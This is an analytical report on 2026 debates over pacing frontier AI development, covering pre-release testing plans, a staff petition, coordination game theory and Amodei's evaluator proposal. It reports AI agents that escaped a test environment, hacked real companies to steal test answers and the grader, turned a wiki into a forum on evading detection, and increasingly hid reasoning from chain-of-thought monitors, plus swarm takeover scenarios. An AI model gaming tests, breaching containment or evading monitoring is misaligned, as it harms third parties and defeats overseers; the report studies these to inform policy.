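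This partly answered Williams and Freund, who had said Anthropic should lobby for stronger rules. It also strengthened the charge of regulatory capture. In 2025 Anthropic had avoided calling for government approval of models before release, which counted against that charge, but Amodei was now asking for it. His compute threshold would still exempt most startups, and he wanted safeguards against political favoritism, but a company trying to catch up with the leaders would have to pass the same tests.

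The proposal would let the government block only the release of models, so it would not directly slow their development. Amodei wrote that AI might soon resemble weaponizable nuclear material more than aircraft, which could call for harsher measures, but he did not want to "get ahead of ourselves". He also proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips among themselves and deny them to adversaries. This is hard to reconcile with the June 4 article, since a global pause would need the consent of the country the coalition was meant to outcompete.

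By mid-July Hassabis and Altman had published plans too, and Axios compared the three. All of them wanted outsiders to examine frontier models before the public could use them, and a body with the power to limit access to the most dangerous ones. All wanted the United States to take the lead, and none wanted a broad crackdown on AI. They disagreed about who should have the final say:

- Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a release from its first day.
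- Hassabis preferred a body like FINRA, through which American brokerage firms police themselves under government supervision. Industry would pay for it, and its reviews would start as voluntary but could become a condition of entering the market.
- Altman took the International Atomic Energy Agency as his model. He proposed an American-led international forum that would certify countries and companies, and use access to frontier models and markets to make them comply.

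Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised Hassabis's plan, and Clark called it "excellent". The government had meanwhile intervened ad hoc twice that summer to restrict or delay access to new models, first Anthropic's and then OpenAI's. Axios pointed out that the three companies already had the lawyers and technical staff for a certification process, while startups and open-source developers would find it much harder. The plans had pre-release testing in common, but Axios did not list a shared limit on how fast companies could develop models among their points of agreement.

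## July 2026: an OpenAI security incident and a petition from lab staff

On July 21, 2026, after the three plans for testing models before release had been published, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed environment during an internal test, reached the internet and broken into other companies' systems. A week later, more than 1,100 employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help prepare a way to slow AI development.

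### The incident and what OpenAI halted

OpenAI had been testing how well its models could attack computer systems. To see their full ability, it had made them less likely to refuse such work and switched off some of the usual safeguards. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had recently released, and a stronger research prototype (OpenAI, 2026). They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, to steal the answers to the test. Axios reported that they had also broken into a second company, Modal Labs, and OpenAI later found that they had entered four accounts on other online services.

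OpenAI concluded that the models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test. They behaved much like Clark's boat-racing program, which collected points instead of finishing the race. OpenAI had asked the models to attack something, but they attacked real companies in order to cheat, and the test environment failed to contain them.

OpenAI wrote that its security team had noticed the unusual activity. But Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with OpenAI's test, and had already reported it to law enforcement. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that Anthropic and Meta later said their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

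OpenAI deactivated the prototype, encrypted it and cut off researchers' access. It said it had never meant to release that model. It also stopped all jobs on its research computers in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided job by job which could safely resume.

On August 18 the company announced a wider halt in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run and much of the work on Astra, its next family of models, were still on hold. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

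The Hugging Face incident, in which Astra had no part, was only one of OpenAI's reasons for slowing Astra's release. OpenAI also had preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability defined in its Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as possibly the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns. The slowdown is also good evidence that a conditional promise can have some effect, since OpenAI had set the threshold in advance and slowed down when a model seemed near it.

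However, the pause lasted only about a ninth of the four months that METR found it took for the length of tasks models could complete to double. OpenAI wrote that the new security work had come at "great cost" and that monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Outside experts told Fortune that the computing for OpenAI's investigation had probably cost $4 million to $15 million, which is little compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

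Toner, the former OpenAI board member, argued that pacing means giving a laboratory "enough time" to meet a reasonable safety standard, rather than imposing a fixed delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On that view, a two-week pause could be enough if OpenAI had a clear standard and met it. The company said in August that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training, but it did not say how much evidence it would need before starting the largest run.

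### Altman's new position

In 2023 Altman dismissed the open letter calling for a six-month pause as "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Forkast. After the Hugging Face incident he told the podcast *Invest Like the Best* that it was the first security incident he had "felt very viscerally". He said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society had time to "harden around some of these new capability levels". On July 29 he told reporters at the Capitol that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials and that it was "in everyone's interest".

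The incident probably changed Altman's sense of urgency more than his policy. On June 8 he and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published *Built for broad benefit* (2026), a plan that included an international organization to coordinate the leading AI projects. The organization would make joint action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. The plan also repeated OpenAI's goal of building an automated AI researcher. In July Altman suggested that slowing could come sooner, but he still said only that it "may" be necessary.

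His reason also only partly fits the incident. A later public release would not have prevented the July attack, because it came from inside OpenAI and one of the models involved was a prototype that the public would never have received. Delaying a model's release while giving defenders early access can give society time to repair its software, but OpenAI's restrictions on training and testing were a better response to this attack.

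### "Pacing the Frontier"

The employees published their statement, "Pacing the Frontier", on July 28. It says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capability might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. It says society may therefore need "the option to buy time", but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing alone and the world lacks the means to slow the whole frontier deliberately.

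The petition's only request is that the US government back international work on the technical and political means to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz printed the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* when 1,224 people had signed. By August 2 the petition had 1,324 signatures, according to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*.

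The senior signers included:

- **Anthropic:** Amodei and his co-founders Clark, Jared Kaplan, Benjamin Mann and Chris Olah.
- **OpenAI:** Pachocki, chief research officer Mark Chen and head of safety Saachi Jain.
- **Google DeepMind:** chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon and Anca Dragan, who leads its work on safety and alignment.
- **Meta:** chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, signed too. Altman did not, though he said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* notes that Amodei's name appeared only after the petition was published, and suggests that he might have waited to avoid pressuring his staff.

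The list had 1,134 signers at launch, according to a copy that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved as *Pacing the Frontier*. Of these, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. In total, 267 signed anonymously. According to a count that Mowshowitz reproduces, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, the signers made up about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. The statement therefore does not show what most employees think. It is much better evidence of what the scientific leadership thinks, because the people who ran research at three competing companies signed it. No leader of those companies had signed the call to prohibit superintelligence nine months earlier.

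Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement as companies, but neither promised to slow down. Anthropic wrote, "We support this petition", and said that its research on recursive self-improvement pointed to the need for such tools. OpenAI was more guarded, saying it believed that "at some point in the future" AI development might accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. It hoped to contribute to work led by the US government.

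The statement does not call for a slowdown now or say what should trigger one, how long it should last, who should decide or what would happen to a company that cheated. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signers, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but want to be able to have one later.

This let people with quite different views sign the same text. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who had also signed the 2025 call for a prohibition, compared the race to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction" and said developers must coordinate to slow down. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, thought the world might soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Their colleague Dean Ball did not know whether slowing would ever be necessary, but thought it would be negligent to have no plan for it.

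Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, called the statement progress but found it much too soft. He wanted it to say that society may need the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz agreed with Soares about the danger but disagreed about tactics, since the word "stop" would have lost many signatures.

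The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky had a simpler objection, quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*: "It is their company. They could just stop." OpenAI's pause partly supports this. A company can stop some of its training for a few weeks without falling behind its competitors, and fixing its own security is in its interest anyway. A long slowdown is harder, as a small example shows.

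### The coordination problem in numbers

Suppose two laboratories, A and B, must each choose whether to slow down or race. Higher numbers mean outcomes a laboratory prefers, counting both its profits and its safety.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B slows, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 1, although each would have had 3 if both had slowed. A laboratory that took Sinofsky's advice would get 0, and its rival would get 4.

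Now suppose a government or treaty imposes a penalty of 2 on any laboratory that races. If B slows, racing brings A 4 − 2 = 2, which is less than the 3 it gets by slowing. If B races, racing brings A 1 − 2 = −1, which is less than the 0 it gets by slowing. Slowing is now the better choice in both cases, so both laboratories slow and each gets 3.

Racing is worth 1 more than slowing in either column, so the penalty deters cheating only if the expected penalty is greater than 1. With a penalty of 2, inspectors must catch a cheat more than half the time. A heavier penalty could make up for weaker inspection. The July incident is discouraging because OpenAI itself took days to connect the attack with its own models, and an outside inspector would usually know less than the company. Still, an inspector looking for a large training run has an easier job than a security team looking for one misbehaving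 program.

The agreement can leave A and B worse off if a third laboratory, C, stays outside it. Suppose that a laboratory that slows while any other races gets 0, while a racer gets 4 if it races alone and 1 if others race too. C faces no penalty, so it races. A and B still slow, because a member that left the agreement would get 1 − 2 = −1 after the penalty. But each of them gets 0, when they would have had 1 if all three had raced, so they would be unwise to sign the agreement.

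When the statement appeared, the economist Christian Catalini objected, "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?" One answer is to include China in the agreement, which is why the signers asked for an international effort. Another is to keep China so far behind that its racing would not matter for a while, which Amodei hoped export controls would do. The second answer looked weaker that July, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 reached the frontier, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*.

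A coordinated slowdown may also create legal trouble for the American companies. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the petition, pointed out that it raises antitrust issues, since competition law can restrict agreements between rivals to hold back their products. That is another reason to involve the government.

All of this assumes, without proving it, that both laboratories are better off when both slow down, with 3 each instead of 1 each. An executive who thinks that the danger is small and that slowing down mainly delays useful products might swap those values, so that racing together is worth 3 to each laboratory and slowing together only 1. Racing is still each laboratory's best choice, but it now also leads to the better joint result, so there is no dilemma to solve and a penalty would only do harm. The example therefore cannot settle whether AI should slow down, but it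 can show why people who already think it should may be unable to slow it down by themselves.

### Zuckerberg's case for sharing superintelligence

On the day the petition appeared, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an opinion article in the *Wall Street Journal*, *The AI Future Is for Everyone* (2026). He wrote that the important question was who would have access to superintelligence, according to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026). He wanted to give every person a "personal superintelligence" that worked for their goals. On August 10 he made the argument at length in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*.

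Zuckerberg thinks the greatest danger from AI is a concentration of power in a company, a government or an AI system. He argues that because people have conflicting values, no single superintelligence could be benevolent to all of them, however carefully its makers aligned it. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he reasons, that person would win unfairly in court, but if everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is today. Similarly, he argues that one person with superhuman hacking skill could break into almost anything, but if everyone had the same skill, people would use it to repair their systems.

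In Zuckerberg's view, a slowdown could itself be dangerous. His worst case is that leading laboratories train powerful models and keep them for themselves, and longer testing before release would be a step toward that. He also wrote that delaying American releases "even by a month" could put American leadership at risk. He proposed instead that developers give the government unfinished versions of new models during training, and provide engineers to help repair critical systems. This would warn the government without delaying public release. But he allowed that a longer delay might sometimes be safer if American companies led by more than a few months. He also supported chip export controls, which puts him closer to Amodei than to Nvidia on that issue.

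The lawyer example works because the two lawyers oppose each other directly and a judge decides. But in biology, a person with superhuman knowledge of viruses could release one long before everyone else could use their knowledge to produce a vaccine. Zuckerberg's answer is to control physical materials, develop cures faster, and change the strategy if harmful cases begin to appear. Waiting for those cases could mean responding very late to a disease that spreads.

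His argument is even weaker on loss of control, which worried the petition's signers most. He writes that people will not adopt personal agents they cannot trust, so if billions of people use and examine them, developers will have solved alignment. But people trust many things that later fail them. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google DeepMind wrote in his comment on the petition that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well but "cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters".

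Zuckerberg does recognize the dilemma in the example above. He writes that once AI systems can improve themselves, any laboratory that does not devote substantial computing power to self-improvement will fall behind. A self-improving system might get 100 times as much intelligence out of the same electricity, and so become more powerful than everyone else combined. He proposes that companies build enough computing capacity to keep up in self-improvement while devoting most of that capacity to what people want.

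His own figure shows the difficulty. If self-improving systems had 10% of the world's computing power and used it 100 times as efficiently, they would have about eleven times the effective power of the other 90%. The balance would survive only if everyone else's agents quickly received the same improvements. He also does not explain what would stop a company from raising the share it spends on self-improvement to get ahead. He says that laboratories should "coordinate and adjust" if they see harmful behavior, but to do that they would need something like the tools the petition asked for.

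Meta had commercial reasons to take this position. Sources, which interviewed Zuckerberg about the August essay, reported that most observers thought Meta was still trying to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI, but that he believed it was "very close to having substantially stronger models". A company in that position would lose more from a slowdown than the leaders would. Zuckerberg did offer one restraint on himself by requiring Meta's independent directors to approve the safety criteria for new models and check each release against them.

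Zuckerberg's employees were divided. Zhao, his chief scientist, signed the petition on the same day that Zuckerberg complained about how much "doom" there was in other developers' talk about AI.

### The dispute over open-weight models

Four days before the petition, a group of companies published another open letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Microsoft organized it, and 235 companies signed, including Amazon, Nvidia and, later, OpenAI. Nvidia's chief executive campaigned for it. The letter argued that closed models can also fail or fall into the wrong hands, and that relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure". It also argued that public weights let many researchers find and repair flaws, and it defended distillation as a normal technique.

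Anthropic did not sign. On July 27 it published a reply in which Amodei asked for mandatory safety testing and a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations", which he thought were helping China catch up. He warned that criminals could use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, but wrote that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models".

Both sides could cite the Hugging Face incident. The company had investigated the attack with its own open-source models, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that AI safety "will be solved in the open". Zuckerberg fairly cited the episode as evidence that open models help defenders. But OpenAI could deactivate its prototype after the attack, which would have been impossible if the weights had been public.

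The Next Web found it odd that OpenAI backed openness and then, within days, a slowdown in development. The two positions are compatible in principle, because openness concerns who may use existing models and a slowdown concerns how fast companies build stronger ones. A government could limit the speed of frontier training and still let developers publish the weights of weaker models, as Meta did on August 10 with Muse Glimmer, which can run on a personal computer.

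Open weights make pacing harder when the models are near the frontier, because they give a laboratory outside any agreement a strong starting point. But if Chinese developers catch up partly by distilling American models, as Amodei believes, a slowdown in the United States would slow them somewhat too, because they would have less to learn from. That would partly answer Catalini, but only for as long as Chinese developers depend on American models.

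## September 2026: developers call for slower capability gains

The employees who signed the July petition wanted a way to slow AI development later. Over ten days in September 2026, beginning with the release of a much more capable model, senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic went further and said companies should start slowing down. OpenAI's chief scientist hoped for voluntary slowdowns, a researcher left Anthropic in protest at the race, and Amodei published a plan for "pacing the frontier".

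### Astra and "An Alien Mind"

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, sixteen days after announcing that much of its work on the Astra family was on hold. The model made major gains in science, coding, cybersecurity and professional work, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. OpenAI's leaders and Nvidia's Jensen Huang spoke openly of AGI's arrival. OpenAI defines AGI as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

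On September 6 OpenAI published two posts. In the first, it said it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, gave the company's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-August OpenAI's researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, and that several teams had stopped holding office hours for technical problems because agents now dealt with most of them. But a person had still needed to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours, and researchers handed over very little high-level planning.

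These figures show that OpenAI was using far more AI labor. They are weaker evidence that its research was advancing faster, because a laboratory can run many more experiments without learning much more.

The second post was *An Alien Mind* (2026), a personal essay by the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He wrote that internal results gave him "a strong expectation" that progress could continue into recursive self-improvement. He was concerned that nobody was prepared for the consequences.

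He distinguishes two kinds of alignment. Goal alignment means an AI tries to accomplish the goal it is given. Value alignment means it keeps to broad principles, such as honesty, even when its instructions conflict or its situation is unlike anything in its training. He considers value alignment more important in the long run. It is hard to achieve because developers cannot be sure how a model will apply what it learned to new situations.

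Developers mostly use two methods to align models, and Pachocki thinks both are fragile. The first rewards a model when its behavior fits written principles. This works well in ordinary cases but depends on which situations the training covered. In the July incident, he writes, the agents refrained from manipulating people but broke other principles that OpenAI had taught them in other settings. The second method trains a model on texts that encourage good conduct. If developers then train it hard enough on very difficult objectives, it can learn to distort its well-meaning thoughts to justify whatever achieves the goal.

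Since neither method is reliable, OpenAI depends on checking how its models turn out, mainly through *chain-of-thought monitoring*, which means reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI rewards good results but tries not to reward or punish the reasoning itself, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. Pachocki reports that this tool is getting weaker. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI often has to supervise those messages. Models are also better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it out.

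He concluded that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He wanted voluntary slowdowns to become common until auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce shared safety standards. He also wrote that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", which leaves OpenAI to decide when that is needed. Anthropic had said in June that a pause by one laboratory would do little except change which laboratory was ahead.

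Pachocki also said the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is that defenders will need powerful, aligned AI to secure computer systems, stop rogue agents and invent new protections against threats such as engineered viruses. He did not think this excused recklessness.

Pachocki's account of OpenAI's priorities is hard to reconcile with his warning. He writes that the company could make its models better at mathematics but puts more effort into recursive self-improvement and automated alignment research, because it believes self-improvement is the only way to stay at the frontier. If OpenAI can choose which abilities to develop first, it can also choose to delay some, yet it was giving priority to the one Pachocki most wanted the world to approach slowly. The lower priority did not hold mathematics back much. On September 8, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased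 model, stronger than Astra, had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems.

### A resignation at Anthropic

In *Pacing consensus*, the novelist Sloan (2026) welcomed the agreement he saw forming within the industry, but doubted that it would spread far into politics. He called the issue "airy and abstract" and thought it might as well be experimental poetry. Two days later, a 27-year-old researcher explained the issue in plain terms.

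On September 8, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then, in 2026, at Anthropic, which he had considered more cautious. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, accusing them of racing to self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduced the post with a count of 172 million views. Coxon added that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives and senior researchers softened their language in public.

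Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed, writing that "Jacob is correct here." He put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that such a plan was not clearly on track.

Coxon gave up a job at one of the world's most successful companies, so it is hard to dismiss his warning as marketing. But he was reporting what people around him believed, and his posts did not reveal a new incident or test result. Hubinger's 10% is also a personal estimate. His remark about the missing plan is more informative to outsiders, because he runs the work that would produce one. The two men did not fully agree, since Coxon considered Anthropic irresponsible and Hubinger still worked there.

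### Amodei's two reasons

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12. In January he had called substantial slowing "fundamentally untenable" and had wanted stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger before asking for severe measures, but he had since changed his mind.

The first was recursive self-improvement, which Amodei held mainly responsible for AI advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer. He also told CBS News, in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*, that the exponential growth was a warning sign that the industry needed to slow down. In the essay he makes the stronger claim that the growth rate itself has risen. Exponential growth alone would be a poor reason to change course in September, because it means growth at a constant percentage rate, and Amodei had been describing AI that way for years.

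There is some public evidence for an acceleration, but little that dates it to the summer of 2026. Anthropic's June article already included METR's estimate that the length of tasks models could complete was doubling every four months instead of every seven. OpenAI's September figures cover the summer, but they measure activity. Pachocki cited internal results that outsiders could not examine. Amodei may well be right, but in September the public largely had to rely on the companies' own claims.

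His second reason was the Hugging Face incident. He described OpenAI's agents as "a fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. The agents did little economic damage, but he thought an equally misaligned and more capable swarm could have caused a catastrophe. He wrote that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it, because similar but less severe incidents had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic.

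### Could a swarm take over the internet?

Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might be able to hijack the whole internet with a lasting botnet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A *botnet* is a network of hijacked computers that an attacker controls remotely. He was describing what agents might be able to do between March and September 2027, so the absence of an attack by then would not prove him wrong.

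The recent trend partly supports the forecast. If the length of tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every four months, it will grow about 2.8-fold in six months and eightfold in twelve. Models had already found security flaws that people had missed for decades, and the July agents had broken into several companies without instructions to do so. A botnet may not require superintelligence, since ordinary malware has hijacked millions of computers.

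Taking over the entire internet would be much harder. The internet consists of many different systems, and their owners can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses. The July agents also ran on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could shut them down. A lasting swarm would need computing power that nobody could easily switch off. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, suggested in an essay that agents might earn money to buy it, according to Axios. METR's measure does not show whether they could, because succeeding at a long software task half the time is very different from avoiding detection for months.

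The forecast also assumes that new agents would be about as misaligned as the ones in July. Pachocki wrote that Astra was "significantly better aligned" than GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved. If that improvement continues, a more capable swarm might be less likely to attack. But he also wrote that the main tool for checking a model's intentions was becoming less reliable, so OpenAI could be less certain of any improvement it saw. Amodei's warning about hacking ability is therefore reasonable, but the evidence for a takeover of the whole internet, or for his dates, is much weaker.

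### What to do with the extra time

Amodei used to object to a pause by asking what you would do with the extra time. He thought the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much, but he calls those of 2026 "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He believes that if slowing down gained even "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, researchers could use that time to greatly reduce the risk. The delay would also give the public time to decide how society should use the technology.

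An extra year would require a considerable slowdown. Suppose the critical level is the ability to build the botnet he fears, and it is twelve months away at the present speed. To gain a year, developers would have to spread the same progress over 24 months, which is half the present speed. The length of tasks that models can complete would then double about every eight months, close to the earlier rate of seven. This is consistent with Amodei's assurance that progress would still seem fast. But if the critical level is only six months away and developers want two more years, they would have to take 30 months, a fifth of the present speed. Each doubling would then take 20 months, which few customers or investors would consider fast.

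Nobody knows whether a year or two is enough to align superintelligence. Hubinger says Anthropic has no plan against which to measure its progress. Pachocki doubts that researchers will soon find a satisfactory theory of how models generalize, at least without help from more powerful AI. He also points out that alignment and capability have often advanced together. Reasoning models, for example, made chain-of-thought monitoring possible. If the next useful method depends on the next generation of models, slowing capability gains will delay it too.

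But researchers still have plenty to learn from existing models, and those models can help with the work. In an experiment that Anthropic reported in June, Claude agents did much better than two human researchers on an alignment problem that people had set. Alignment researchers could therefore get far more done in a year in 2027 than they could in 2023. Research time is also more useful now than it will be later, because chain-of-thought monitoring is declining but researchers can still read much of current models' reasoning.

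This is a good case for taking more time even if alignment is not finished within two years, but it depends on companies spending that time on safety. A developer could slow its largest training runs but use its staff to make existing models cheaper or more profitable. Amodei acknowledged this danger when he wrote that the stakes were too high for pacing to be "an empty exercise".

### The three steps

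Amodei proposed three steps, which do not have to happen strictly in order:

| Step | What would happen | Who would have to act | Status on September 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside assessors with lasting, employee-like access would check safety practices and report incidents | Each frontier developer, and governments if they made it compulsory | Anthropic committed to it |
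| Democratic coordination | Frontier developers in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress" | The companies, with government support where coordination is legally difficult | Proposal |
| Global coordination | Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones and ways to verify them | The United States, China and other governments | Proposal |

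The commitment to embedded evaluators bound only Anthropic and did not require it to slow down. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reports that the evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish their findings without the company's editorial control. They would examine both the training process and the finished models. Amodei named METR as the kind of group he had in mind.

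He put evaluators first because they could make later promises verifiable. A limit on AI-run research is of little use if rivals cannot tell who is keeping to it, and inspectors who work off-site cannot see what a company's agents are doing. Evaluators with a duty to report incidents would also make it much harder for companies to keep quiet about them. Nolan reports that, after the July attack, researchers discovered OpenAI had kept quiet about an earlier case in which rogue agents hijacked a German programming wiki. The agents made more than 15,000 edits and turned it into a message board for tips on evading restrictions and detection.

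The measures are less certain to prevent an attack. Commenting on Amodei's essay, Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, said it was not clear to him that they addressed the risk. An experienced evaluator might have noticed before July that OpenAI's closed test environment was not secure. But in Amodei's summary, evaluators verify, report and help assess, so a company could still run the test despite their warning.

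Coordination among democracies is the step that could limit speed. Its effect depends largely on what "unchecked" means. If it means progress that outside evaluators have not examined, a company with enough evaluators might go as fast as it liked. If it means AI improving AI with little human control, the companies must agree on how much control is enough. That November, Amodei (2026) took the idea further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, with principles for legislation.

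For global coordination, Amodei suggested starting with agreements that served every country's interests, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Governments could accept such a ban without giving up much, because none of them wants terrorists to obtain these weapons. The ban would restrict only one use of AI and would not slow the race to build more capable systems, but it might build trust and experience with verification before governments attempted a harder agreement.

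In *The Race to What?*, the education writer Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei asserts the grave danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard asks how a small advantage in models would lead to military domination when energy, manufacturing and alliances also matter. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those.

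Amodei could reply that both dangers are real, since a country may have reason to fear a rival's AI as well as its own. But the first danger is a reason to speed up and the second is a reason to slow down, and how much the democracies can slow down depends on how far ahead they are. Amodei thinks the United States could take part in coordinated pacing without losing its lead. Little of that lead remained after a Chinese model reached the frontier in July, so without China's participation the second step might have to be small or brief.

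### What Altman and Musk endorsed

Altman and Musk both responded within a day. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported that Musk wrote "Dario is right" on X. The post did not commit xAI to anything, and signing the 2023 pause letter had not kept Musk from starting the company.

Altman was more specific. In a reply reproduced by the blogger Manton Reece, he agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said the subject had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks. He called independent evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea" and promised that OpenAI would do the same and share more soon. He did not offer a limit on training or AI-run research, set a date for the evaluators to start, or mention Amodei's request that governments require such evaluators.

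That last omission matters because OpenAI had been resisting compulsory checks. Axios reported that New York Assemblymember Alex Bores pointed to the company's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. A company can sincerely welcome evaluators it has invited and still oppose a badly written audit law, but inviting evaluators lets it choose them and set the terms of their work.

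Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, counted three chief executives calling for a slowdown, not including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Hassabis had less need to change his position, because he had said in January that he would favor a pause if every company and country joined in, and in July he had proposed an industry body to review new models. The Times of Israel reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to give evaluators access, but it mentioned no such promise from Google. A slowdown among American developers would be hard to maintain without Google, which has its own chips and frontier models.

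### Should companies set their own pace?

Dave Karpf, a George Washington University professor who studies technology companies, accepted that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and that Amodei believed what he wrote, but he objected to Amodei's role. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argued that the AI industry cannot be trusted to regulate itself and that Amodei would revise his proposals whenever they hindered Anthropic. He noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and wrote that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public".

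Much of Karpf's case concerns a precedent Amodei had cited, the banking supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. At the largest American banks, government examiners can work on site for long periods, read internal records and question staff. If they find a serious problem, their agency can order the bank to fix it and can impose fines, and the bank cannot make the examiners leave. Anthropic's evaluators would have similar access but no such power, and they would be there at Anthropic's invitation.

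Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees they work beside, he expects them to eventually apply for jobs at the company. If they earn the same, he thinks the money will come from Anthropic's investors. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraud it failed to stop. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who considers METR too small and not independent enough, and says Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has.

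Amodei called on governments to make other frontier companies accept embedded evaluators too, which weighs against Karpf's claim that he wants people to trust the industry to regulate itself. According to Murphy, Amodei also wanted laboratories to work with government to formalize the arrangement. In June he had proposed a federal agency that could block the release of a dangerous model. A company can admit evaluators long before a legislature passes a law, and the evaluators' early experience might help lawmakers write a better one.

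METR's record also counts against the charge that it cannot criticize Anthropic. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's argument that there was very little catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. After seeing material that Anthropic did not publish, METR wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." A captured evaluator would be unlikely to publish that, but one critical review cannot show how METR would behave after years inside the company.

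The problem of pay has a possible solution too. Fees from national banks fund their main federal regulator, but a bank cannot choose its examiners or cut their salaries. AI developers could likewise pay into a fund that someone else controls. Karpf would go further and have government set the rules. He cites Lina Khan, the former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who suggested that the agency could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm. Liability would give developers a reason to be careful even where no evaluator was looking, but courts usually act after the damage is done, which would be too late to prevent the kind of catastrophe that Amodei fears.

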